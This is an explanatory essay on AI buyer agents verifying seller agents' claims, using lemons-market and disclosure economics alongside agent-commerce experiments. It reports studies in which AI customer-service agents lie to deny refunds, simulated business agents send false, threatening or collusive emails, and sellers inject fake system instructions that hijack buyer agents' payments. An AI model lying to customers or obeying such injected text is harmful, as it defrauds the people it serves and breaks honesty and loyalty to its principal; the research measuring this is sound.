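# Buyer-Side AI Agents as Adversarial Verifiers of Seller AI Claims

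## Buyer agents, seller agents and the claims between them

A buyer agent is an AI system that searches for goods, questions sellers, gives advice or makes purchases on behalf of a consumer. A seller agent is an AI system that describes, prices or sells goods on behalf of a business. Many of the messages between them contain claims about the goods, such as that a laptop has 16 GB of memory, a ticket is refundable or a blender is quiet. The seller's side usually knows more about the goods, and it earns money when the buyer's side believes a favourable claim. Economists have long studied how well buyers can check such claims and what they should do with those they cannot check, and AI researchers have more recently begun to study these questions for buyer agents.

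An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, use the word for both sides of a sale. A principal may be a consumer with a shopping assistant or a business whose agent deals with consumers and their assistants. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that in law a human agent also agrees to act under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty and can face financial or even criminal penalties for misbehaving. Software can't consent or be penalized, so the companies that build and deploy a buyer agent have to ensure that it acts in the consumer's interest.

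Both kinds of agent are in use at the end of 2026. On the buyer's side, OpenAI offers personal assistants called dots to paying users of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's 2 December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. It can also look for a better deal when an internet bill goes up. These jobs depend on prices and published terms, and hardly at all on whether a description of the goods is true. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that Meta is also rolling out a shopping agent.

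On the seller's side, Walmart has an assistant named Sparky and the home-improvement chain Lowe's has one named Mylow. In November 2026, the e-commerce companies BigCommerce and Firmly launched agents for other merchants, according to the PYMNTS trade-press report *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026). Walmart shoppers who use Sparky spend 40% more per order, and Lowe's customers who use Mylow are three times more likely to buy. These figures indicate that retailers measure sales, but they do not establish that the agents caused the difference, because people who open a shop's assistant may already be keener to buy than people who don't.

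A buyer agent cannot question a shop that blocks it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes how retailers differ in how much access they give outside agents, with Amazon blocking them. A sale with an AI agent on each side is therefore possible only at some retailers.

### The lemons problem

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why a knowledge gap between sellers and buyers can do more harm than the occasional bad purchase. Its example is the used car market, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners learn over time whether their car is good, but buyers can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which is too low to persuade owners of good cars to sell.

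In his numerical version, car quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Nobody buys, because this is less than the price at every *p*.

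The same arithmetic applies to refurbished laptops. Suppose the firms that hold them value them at anything from nothing to $1,000, evenly spread, and buyers value each laptop at 50% more than the firm holding it does. At a price of $1,000, every laptop is on offer, but the average one is worth $750 to a buyer. If the price falls to $750, the firms withdraw the best quarter of the stock, and the average remaining laptop is worth about $560 to a buyer. The price drops again, the firms withdraw the next-best laptops, and the cycle continues until the price falls to zero.

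This happens because owners know more about each car than buyers do. Akerlof showed that when both are equally unsure, the trade goes ahead. Even with unequal knowledge, the market in this example would survive if buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did. Akerlof chose cars for clarity rather than realism. A milder effect carries over to real markets, where sellers of good items tend to withdraw and average quality tends to fall. He also concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place because bad sellers have driven down the price.

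Akerlof's sellers offer cars but make no claims about them. Letting them make claims changes little by itself, since the owner of a lemon can say the same thing as the owner of a good car. Claims start to matter when somebody can check them, even partially. Suppose a buyer agent could establish only whether a laptop belongs to the better half of the stock, the machines that their holders value at $500 or more. At a price of $1,000, every firm with such a machine would sell, and the average one would be worth $1,125 to a buyer. All of the better half would trade again, although the market for the worse half would still collapse.

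Historically, merchants supplied such checks. Akerlof observed that anyone who can identify good cars and guarantee them can earn up to the full difference between the owners' price and the buyers' price. A buyer agent would give consumers some of that skill. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to help in markets such as used cars and insurance by cross-referencing sources and finding discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. This forecast can hold only for claims that can be checked against a source other than the seller.

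### Three kinds of claim

A seller agent might make three claims about a refurbished laptop: "16 GB of memory", "the battery holds 90% of its capacity" and "all worn parts were replaced". The claims differ in when, if ever, the buyer's side can find out whether they are true.

The memory claim is an inspection claim, which the buyer's side can test before paying. A buyer agent can ask for the serial number and look up the configuration with the manufacturer. The lookup is conclusive only if the number belongs to the machine on sale and nobody has changed the memory since it left the factory. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, calls such attributes search qualities and gives the style of a dress as an example. Sellers gain little by lying about them, because the customer discovers the lie before paying. But a customer who has already travelled to the shop may buy a slightly worse dress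 than the advertisement promised, so a seller can exaggerate by up to the cost of the trip. Software can compare fifty shops in a minute at almost no cost, so this incentive to exaggerate should shrink.

The battery claim is an experience claim, which the buyer can test only after delivery or use. Nelson's example is the taste of a brand of canned tuna. The buyer's main power is to refuse to buy again, and Nelson worked out when that is enough to keep a seller honest. A firm's profit is its margin on first sales plus its margin on repeat sales, less the cost of advertising. Truthful claims raise the chance of a repeat sale, so the firm does best by telling the truth if lying would not increase its profit from first sales, or if the firm could make the claim true at no cost. "This is a stomach remedy" generally meets this test, but "This is the most soothing stomach remedy" does not, and Nelson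 concluded that the second claim carries no information.

The laptop battery meets neither condition. A better figure attracts more first-time buyers, and the seller would have to pay for a new battery to make it true. Most people also buy a laptop only every few years, so the threat of buying elsewhere next time has little effect.

"All worn parts were replaced" is a credence claim, which the buyer cannot reliably test even after use. If the laptop runs well for two years, the owner still cannot tell whether the fan was replaced, because the old one might have lasted that long. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this third category to Nelson's two. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe the frauds it allows: an expert may do too little work, do more than the customer needs, or charge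 for work not done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician, or a member of a physician's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. The study is old and other explanations are possible, but the result is consistent with experts treating customers differently when the customers can judge the advice.

The kind of fraud an expert is tempted to commit depends on what the customer can verify. If a garage gets paid only when the car runs, and the customer cannot see what the mechanic did, the garage profits most by making a small repair and billing for a large one. If the customer can see the work but cannot tell whether the car needed it, the garage profits by doing more work than necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that prices alone can make experts honest when customers are alike, diagnosis and repair are hard to separate, and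 the customer can either verify the work or hold the expert liable for a bad result.

These labels fit claims better than they fit products. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of the field, recommends applying them to attributes instead of goods, because a single product, such as the laptop, can have attributes of all three kinds. A claim can also move from one category to another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part is proof that the mechanic changed something, and a customer who can read the wear on it learns whether the change was necessary. A refurbisher who photographs and logs each discarded part does something similar for the laptop, and a battery test that the buyer agent can run remotely before payment would turn an experience claim into an inspection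 claim. Much of what a buyer agent can achieve therefore depends on whether sellers have reason to produce such evidence.

### From claim to recourse

A sale between agents happens in stages, and a false claim can be discovered at several of them. First, the seller agent makes its claims, which can be false without being lies. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, notes that a language model can restate an uncertain source with confidence or act on an outdated availability figure. The buyer loses the same amount whether or not the seller meant to deceive, but a seller who did will also prepare for the buyer's questions.

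The buyer agent may then ask for the serial number, the date of the battery test and the list of replaced parts, and compare the answers with outside records, although current shopping agents often do this poorly. It may also challenge the claim through a procedure such as debate, in which opposing AI systems argue before a judge. The new technical standards for agent commerce do not verify sellers' claims. The Agentic Commerce Protocol covers the exchange of messages at checkout, the Agent Payments Protocol covers authority to pay, and the Universal Commerce Protocol gives agents, businesses and payment providers a common way to interact. As Sfiris observes, a message can be valid under such a protocol while the commercial premise behind it is false. For example, a digital signature on "the battery holds 90% of its capacity" establishes who sent the statement but not whether it is true.

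Next, someone decides whether to buy, and on what terms. After delivery, the buyer may have recourse: a return, a refund, a complaint, or a warrant, which is money the seller staked on the claim and forfeits to the buyer if the claim turns out to be false. Recourse works well for the battery claim because the buyer can test the battery in the first week. It is much less useful for the worn parts, since a buyer who never discovers the falsehood won't ask for the money back. A seller who expects refund requests also has a reason to make more careful claims at the start of the sequence.

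### Advising and deciding

Either a person or the agent itself may make the decision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the AI "proxy consumer" as a system that makes recommendations, purchases, or both. An advising agent reports to a human who makes the choice, while a deciding agent commits the principal's money on its own. Real products mix the two roles. For example, a dot finds the price drop unprompted but waits for approval before it starts the refund request.

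Findings from an experiment on agents that advise may not apply to agents that decide, or vice versa. A person reviews an advising agent's verdict and may catch a mistake, or may overrule a correct verdict because the seller's pitch was appealing. A deciding agent's verdict gets no such review. Sfiris makes the related point that ordinary shopping tolerates a good deal of ambiguity because human buyers interpret descriptions, notice changes and confirm the cart themselves.

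Hadfield and Koh argue that purchasing agents' mistakes do not distort market prices if each consumer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But if a million households rely on one model, a sentence that misleads it for one household may mislead it for all of them. Those errors would lean the same way instead of averaging out, and sellers have a strong incentive to find such sentences.

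### Completeness and soundness

Completeness and soundness, two terms from the theory of proof systems, describe how good a check is. A check is complete if a seller with a true claim can get that claim through it, and sound if false claims fail it no matter what the seller says. A buyer agent can easily achieve one without the other, completeness by accepting every claim or soundness by rejecting every claim.

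Suppose the buyer agent accepts a screenshot of a battery report as proof of the 90% figure. Honest sellers can easily supply one, so completeness is high, but soundness is close to zero because anybody can edit a screenshot. If the agent refuses all documents from the seller, it rejects forgeries but also rejects the honest refurbisher who has no other evidence. Both failures worsen the lemons problem, because poor soundness lets bad machines sell at the price of good ones and poor completeness prevents the owner of a good machine from getting more than the average price.

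Soundness is a stricter requirement than a low error rate. A buyer agent might catch 95 of every 100 false claims in a sample of ordinary listings and still be unsound, because a seller agent can keep trying different phrasings or documents until a false claim gets through.

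## Checking a claim against evidence

To check a seller's claim reliably, a buyer agent needs evidence the seller cannot alter. The agent extracts the claim from the seller's message, finds a source the seller does not control, compares the two, and decides what to do if the evidence is missing.

### The steps, and where they break

Suppose a seller agent describes a refurbished laptop as "16 GB of memory, battery at 90%, all worn parts replaced, now $480, was $950". Extraction means turning this into separate statements, each precise enough to be false. "Battery at 90%" is too vague because it could mean that the battery holds 90% of its original capacity or that somebody charged it to 90% before taking the photograph. A badly worn battery can be charged to 90%, so the buyer agent has to ask which one the seller means. "Was $950" is also too vague because it could refer to the shop's price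 last week or the manufacturer's price for a new machine four years ago.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) checked the factual claims in thousands of emails between AI agents in a simulation. A language model listed the claims in each email, and ordinary code compared them with the simulation's log. Most of the difficulties arose in extracting the claims. The researchers repeated the procedure with three different models, and of 472 disagreements about flagged emails, 339 arose because one model had missed the claim. The code gave conflicting verdicts in only 2. A missed claim never causes a false alarm, but it goes unchecked, which benefits a dishonest seller.

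The manufacturer's record settles the memory claim only if the seller has not copied the serial number from a better machine. To check this, the buyer agent can ask for a remote session in which a diagnostic program reads the serial number, memory and battery capacity together. A dishonest seller would then need an actual laptop that matches the claims. To check the old price, the agent can consult price archives and other shops. The independence of sources matters more than their number, because ten comparison sites that all copied "16 GB" from the seller's product feed add no evidence beyond the seller's own claim.

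Comparing a claim with a good source can still give the wrong answer. If the manufacturer's record shows 8 GB, the refurbisher may have added memory since, so the claim could still be true. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with cash balances, which changed throughout each simulated day. Checking a stated balance against a single logged figure marked too many honest statements as false, so they left those claims out of their count. The buyer agent should ask whether the laptop was upgraded, because rejecting it outright may mean losing a good offer from an honest seller.

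The buyer agent usually can't check a claim like "all worn parts replaced" against an outside source. It can ask for invoices or photographs, insist on a return period, offer less money, or look for another laptop. The usual mistake is to treat the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation and tell the principal that the parts are new. An outage on the manufacturer's website is no evidence against the seller, but refusing to give the serial number is the seller's choice, and the agent can draw a conclusion from it.

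### How many false claims there are to catch

The emails that Li and colleagues studied come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Typically, four AI agents each receive $500 and run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices and email one another, and they can transfer money or products. Their instructions tell them to run the business profitably and contain nothing for or against honesty.

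Across 20 such years, agents built on 13 models sent 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues labelled 12.6% of them misaligned, a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, threats and collusion. When two other models did the labelling, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails, or roughly one in twelve of all emails sent, contained false factual claims.

These agents were mainly competitors, not buyer and seller, so the figure does not measure how often seller agents mislead customers. The subject of the false claims is more relevant, because about 85% concerned past actions, either payments or product transfers. Seller agents also make claims about past actions, such as "your refund went out yesterday" or "we replaced the fan in March".

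Li and colleagues found little sign that the senders meant to deceive. They had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and their main labelling model found no stated intention to mislead in any of these summaries. The other two models found one in a handful of cases. All three would have missed any plan that the summaries left out, so deliberate deception may have been more common than these results suggest.

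The agents had tools for checking their own claims but seldom used them just before writing. Of 755 emails containing a claim that a tool could settle, only about a fifth came straight after a check of at least one such claim. Of the claims that agents made just after a relevant check, 44.1% were false, compared with 29.1% of the rest. This is more likely because agents turn to their tools in complicated situations, where mistakes are easier to make, than because checking made them less accurate. After adjustment for the type of claim and the model, the difference was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.95 to 2.51), but there was still no sign that checking helped.

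In the same emails, more capable models, measured by the profit they made running a vending business alone, were not reliably more honest. The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times higher if it had recently received one from the same correspondent. The data are observational, but they suggest that a buyer agent that bluffs about its budget may get less truthful answers.

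A false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that first checks whether a model can give the correct answer. Each of 18 models played a customer-service agent in eight areas, including retail refunds, health insurance and vehicle recalls. Before the conversation, the researchers showed the model the policy and the customer's record and asked, in neutral terms, what the customer was owed. They scored only the cases the model answered correctly. The model then received a private business objective that favoured denying the customer's request, with no instruction to lie, and dealt with a simulated customer for up to ten turns.

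On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. When the researchers told the agents to deny what the customer was owed and invent a reason, the average rose to about 69%. GPT-5.5 never lied even then, but Gemini 3.5 Flash went from under 40% to about 85%. A business that wants a dishonest agent can therefore choose a model that lies often or instruct one to lie, and a buyer agent normally doesn't see which model the business chose or what instructions it wrote.

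Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies involved a false policy, such as an invented rule about opened packages. A buyer agent can check such a rule against a published returns policy. Omissions, which featured in 88% of the lies about security deposits, are harder to catch because a procedure that starts by extracting claims has no claim to check when the seller leaves something out.

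Seller agents may lie less if they expect a check, as Nelson argued for human sellers and inspection claims. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, provide some indirect evidence from professional tasks outside commerce. They tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair were identical, except that one added pressure, a reward, a conflict between goals or a gap in verification. These additions increased deception in every model. When they were present, deception was less common in software tasks with executable checks than in medical, legal and financial work. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were exceptions, deceiving in 68% and 64% of the coding tasks, but in only 36% of the tasks that involved reporting what a tool had returned. Software also differs from medicine and law in many other ways, so the checks may not fully explain the difference.

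### How often buyer agents are fooled

Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test of nine AI models across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If the runs were split equally, each model shopped 684 times and the other eight bought the deal about 42% of the time on average. A clean record over that many attempts would be good evidence that Claude Opus would rarely buy this particular deal. It would be weaker evidence of soundness, because a scammer can rewrite a failed offer and try again.

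Visa tested shopping agents on ordinary shopping tasks, such as buying a television, and they failed nearly half the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest.

Totals like these do not show why an agent bought a fake deal. It may never have looked for evidence, it may have looked and found nothing, or it may have found warning signs and paid anyway. The remedy depends on the cause. A rule that forces a lookup before every payment would help an agent that does not look, but not one that ignores what it finds.

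### Failure to look

Some of the clearest evidence of agents not checking claims comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation of markets with up to 100 AI customer agents and 300 AI business agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. In the restaurant version, each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music or outdoor seating. A search returned only names and descriptions, so the customer agent had to message a restaurant to learn its prices and whether it had a terrace.

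The scoring penalized agents for acting on an unverified assumption that turned out to be false. If an order met every requirement, the customer gained a fixed value, set at twice the average price of the items they wanted, minus the price paid. Otherwise, the customer lost the price paid. An agent that paid $20 for a $20 meal therefore scored +20 if the restaurant had the terrace and −20 if it did not.

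When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain for customers. The agents did worse with longer lists of search results. With 100 results instead of 3, the customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that explored more did not get better results.

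The customer agents also chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. Agents that do this miss an easy way to check a claim, which is to compare offers. If one shop sells a laptop for half of what two others charge for the same model, the difference is a reason to look more closely, but an agent that pays the first shop right away won't notice it.

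Bansal and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small Qwen3 models. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may be more patient.

In a more recent experiment, agents still skipped easy checks. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight language models in a simulated shop, run by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect product details. Skipping a check can be sensible if the check costs more than it is likely to save. But the effect of vague instructions suggests that a laptop buyer may do better with "check the memory and the battery before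 you buy" than with "find me a good laptop".

Agents also rely on shortcuts. The ABxLab project at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models, changing prices, ratings and psychological nudges on the page. These features and the order of the products largely determined what the agents bought. An agent that picks the top-rated laptop has not checked whether the ratings are genuine.

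Trust can also stop an agent from checking the evidence. KnownLieBench let simulated customers look up their own record and the company's policy at any time, but varied how much they trusted the company's agent at the start. When that agent ran on one of the 11 models that lied most, distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies it told without instruction, and trusting customers caught 32%. The agents lied to both groups about equally often. The simulation made customers check less when they trusted more, so the result does not show how a commercial buyer agent would behave, but it does give an idea of how many lies an agent can miss by not using available records.

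In the same test, trust could recover after honest conversations. But if a buyer agent checks less after a series of honest sales, a seller can save its lie for an expensive order. A safer rule would tie the amount of checking to the money at stake, whatever the seller's record.

### Failure to find

An agent looking for evidence may find only what a scammer has put there. Scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real online stores, and shopping agents often can't tell the difference, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). The data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands, as reported in Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). Reading such a page more carefully helps little if the scammer has copied the photographs, specifications and returns policy from the real shop. The agent needs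 outside evidence, such as the age of the web address or a link from the brand's official site.

The problem gets worse when a real shop closes. The retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next, but shoppers kept looking for its old website. Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* describes how scammers put up lookalike pages. Ask Silver, a scam-detection service, found that cloned stores were appearing in ChatGPT's shopping results. People who ordered from them lost money and exposed their payment details. A model relying on older training data would identify Russell & Bromley as a genuine retailer, which would make the fake more convincing.

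To measure how often this happens, the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether those brands shipped internationally and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real or defunct retailers, and others sold knockoffs. Focal News gives a higher figure from Podqi, over 18%, which also counts invalid websites.

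Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment and 9% warned the user. Scam sites were most likely to displace smaller brands, perhaps because fewer independent pages mention those brands' real addresses. The chatbots only gave advice, so a person could still notice an odd web address before paying.

Agents also consult sources that don't contain the information they need. In Vending-Bench Arena, the inventory tools showed only current stock, so agents could not use them to establish whether a past transfer of products had taken place. Li and colleagues found that agents had checked inventory immediately before 51% of their false claims about transfers, compared with 16% of their true ones. A buyer agent would make the same mistake if it tested the laptop's fan to find out whether the refurbisher had replaced it, since an old fan can also pass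 the test.

### Failure to act on what was found

Sometimes the agent has the evidence but gives it too little weight. F-Secure's *Cozy sweater cold scam* describes a test in which a writer for the security company told ChatGPT about a sweater from a fraudulent advertisement and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the shop and reported that the sweater cost $59.99, down from $199 in a retirement sale, with only six left. It also mentioned negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card for protection.

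That advice has some value because a card payment may be easier to recover. But the bad reviews should have changed the recommendation itself, and ChatGPT repeated the sale price and the shortage as if they were facts. This was a single test by a company that sells scam protection, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

In Vending-Bench Arena, Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments, all of which the sender could have checked against its own bank ledger. The sender had read the ledger within the previous simulated day in 73% of cases, and at some earlier point in all of them. These agents were making their own claims, whereas a buyer agent judges someone else's, but the same weakness could harm a buyer. For example, a buyer agent might read a shop's 14-day returns policy and later that day accept the seller agent's promise of 30 days.

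One possible remedy is to take the comparison away from the language model, as Li and colleagues did in their own checks. The model would extract the claim and fetch the record, and fixed code would block the payment if the two disagreed. This could work for memory, prices and return periods, which are easy to write in a standard form. It would be much harder for claims such as "quiet" or "in good condition".

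### Claims with no source to consult

Bansal and colleagues also tested what customer agents do when they cannot check a claim. The agents in Magentic Marketplace could search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay. They had no outside records, so everything they learned about a business came from the business itself.

Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add false awards and certifications to their descriptions. Others invented customer reviews, made alarming claims about competitors, or inserted text disguised as system instructions to the customer's agent. The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

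Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful inserted instructions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and one of the Qwen3 models did much worse, and inserted instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and invented reviews were particularly effective on GPT-OSS-20b and the Qwen3 model.

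An agent that obeys inserted instructions has failed at extraction, because it has treated the seller's text as an order from its own side. Outside evidence would not help it until it reads that text as a claim. The agents that fell for a false award did recognize a claim about the restaurant's quality, but they let it influence their choice without any support beyond the restaurant's word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not show that the award was false either. It avoided the loss by giving the award almost no weight, although the same policy would also ignore a genuine award.

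## Discounting claims that cannot be checked

When a buyer agent can't check a claim, it still has to decide how much to believe it. Discounting means giving a claim less weight because the seller gains from being believed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, determines the size of the discount.

Suppose 1,000 refurbished laptops are on sale and 700 have a good battery, one that holds at least 90% of its original capacity. Every seller with a good battery says so, and so do 80% of the sellers with a bad battery. The buyer agent then hears the claim about 940 laptops, 700 of which have a good battery. The claim raises the chance of a good battery from 70% to only about 74%.

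Now suppose the agent can run a battery test that 95% of good batteries and 20% of bad ones pass. Of the 940 laptops, 665 with good batteries and 48 with bad ones pass, so a laptop that passes has a good battery about 93% of the time. A laptop that fails still has a 15% chance of having a good battery, because a few good batteries fail the test.

The test is stronger evidence than the claim because bad batteries rarely pass the test, but their sellers usually make the claim. Sellers of good batteries make the claim 1.25 times as often as sellers of bad ones, and good batteries pass the test 4.75 times as often as bad ones. Multiplying the starting odds of 7 to 3 by both ratios gives odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance that the battery is good. This calculation is valid only if the test's errors are unrelated to whether the seller makes the claim. If the sellers who lie also know how to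 fool the test, more than 20% of their batteries will pass.

If a good battery makes the laptop worth $100 more to the principal, the claim alone justifies paying about $4 more, and a passed test justifies another $19.

The share of bad sellers who lie is the hardest number to find. The models in KnownLieBench lied in about a quarter of conversations without being told to, and in about 69% when instructed to. If bad laptop sellers lied at the lower rate, the claim would raise the chance of a good battery to 90%, but at the higher rate it would raise it to only 77%. If all of them lied, the claim would not change the buyer's estimate at all. A buyer agent that knows nothing about a seller should therefore stay close to its starting estimate.

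### Reading silence

A seller's silence is also evidence, since in the example all 60 sellers who say nothing about the battery have a bad one. This inference depends on sellers with good batteries always saying so. Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why they might.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product. He cannot misreport it, either because a demonstration would expose him or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom found that the buyer then adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is bad, and the salesman discloses everything that matters, a process economists call unravelling.

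Suppose laptops come in three qualities, in equal numbers, worth $300, $400 and $500 to a buyer. Each seller knows their laptop's quality and can prove it at no cost. The buyer pays what they expect the laptop to be worth.

If nobody proves anything, every laptop sells for the average of $400. The seller of a $500 laptop can get more by proving its quality, and so does. A silent seller must now have a $300 or a $400 laptop, so the price of an unproven laptop falls to $350. That gives the seller of a $400 laptop a reason to disclose too. Only the $300 laptops remain unproven, and their sellers gain nothing from silence because the buyer can infer what those laptops are worth.

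The same suspicion applies to vague statements. In Milgrom's example, a seller says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer may infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. A sceptical buyer agent would read "battery at 80% or better" as 80%.

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) surveys the ways unravelling can fail. One is that proof costs money. If a certificate costs $60, the seller of a $500 laptop still buys one, because the remaining $440 is more than a seller can get by staying silent. The seller of a $400 laptop doesn't buy one, because that would leave $340, less than the $350 they can get by staying silent. The buyer therefore can't tell the two lower qualities apart, and they sell at the same price.

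Unravelling is also incomplete if some sellers have no proof to show. Suppose half of the sellers at each quality have a battery report and the others never ran the test. Those with a report on a $400 or $500 laptop disclose it. The silent group then contains all the $300 laptops and half of the $400 and $500 ones, so its average value is $375. If the buyer pays that average, a seller hiding a bad report gets $75 too much, and an honest seller of a $500 laptop without a report gets $125 too little. A buyer agent can reduce this problem by offering to run the test itself. If the test takes only a few minutes and any seller can accept the offer, not having a report is no longer an innocent reason to provide no proof.

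Information that was once correct can also be out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) analyses parties who hold an exact observation of something that changes and privately know how old it is. When certifying the observation's age costs anything, only those with sufficiently fresh observations do so. A buyer agent should therefore suspect that an undated stock level is old.

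Limited attention is a further obstacle. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Software can read a full diagnostic log, which removes much of this limit.

When a seller can present only a few facts, their order can carry information. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a seller who can prove only one of a product's attributes. If the convention is to show the first good attribute on a fixed list, a seller who shows the third reveals that the first two are bad. A buyer agent could impose such a list by always asking about the memory, then the battery, then the screen.

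Most online shops post a fixed price, which also weakens unravelling. If all three kinds of laptop cost $380 and the average is worth $400, a buyer agent might accept without any proof. The seller of the laptop worth $500 would then gain nothing by disclosing, and the laptop worth $300 would also sell for $380. But Ben-Porath and colleagues show that another outcome is possible, in which the buyer assumes the worst about an unproven product and refuses it, so sellers of good products prove their quality. Which outcome occurs depends on what sellers expect buyers to do. One agent that demands proof may lose the product to a less demanding customer, but if many agents demanded proof, sellers would have a reason to supply it.

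### Rival sellers

Competition may help a buyer who lacks information, since one seller might reveal what another hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works for information the buyer can verify once someone provides it.

They found that competition may be unnecessary if the buyer reasons strategically, knows which facts matter and understands what each seller wants. Such a buyer notices when a fact is missing and infers that it is unfavourable. For a buyer who lacks these skills, competition is not generally enough. A person who has never heard of a battery's cycle count won't notice that two competing sellers both left it out. A buyer agent may have an advantage, because its language model has usually been trained on a good deal of text about what can go wrong with a used laptop.

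Competition between sellers can make up for a buyer's lack of sophistication when the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. The buyer may then need little evidence to learn the truth. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an example by Lipman and Seppi in which one party states a figure and an opponent can disprove any one wrong figure. The opponent needs to disprove only the stated figure, so the first party does best to state the true one. Procedures that put opposing advocates before a judge rely on similar reasoning.

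Rival shops are often less able to correct each other. A shop would like the buyer to know that a competitor's laptop has a worn battery, but it has probably never seen that laptop. It may know that the model has a faulty hinge, but if it stocks the same model, it has the same reason to keep quiet. According to Milgrom and Roberts, in some settings competition and sceptical buyers are enough only in combination.

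When sellers can't prove their claims, competition may encourage lying. In *Trust me* (2022), an experiment with human buyers and sellers, sellers of low-quality products tended to lie more when they competed. This was true even of sellers who disliked lying and felt guilty about it. Buyers' beliefs and purchases were much the same with and without competition, so they did not adjust enough for the extra lying.

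### When nothing can be proved

Unravelling requires proof, but many messages from a seller agent come without any. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and the listener cannot verify them. Crawford and Sobel published the standard model in 1982, and Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned it into a test of language models.

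In the model, a sender knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a receiver wants to estimate it correctly. The sender wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, the bias. With a bias of 12 points, the sender of a product of quality 20 wants the receiver to believe 32, and would say 32 if the receiver believed whatever number the sender gave. If the receiver learned to subtract 12, the sender would say 44, so exact numbers cannot stay reliable.

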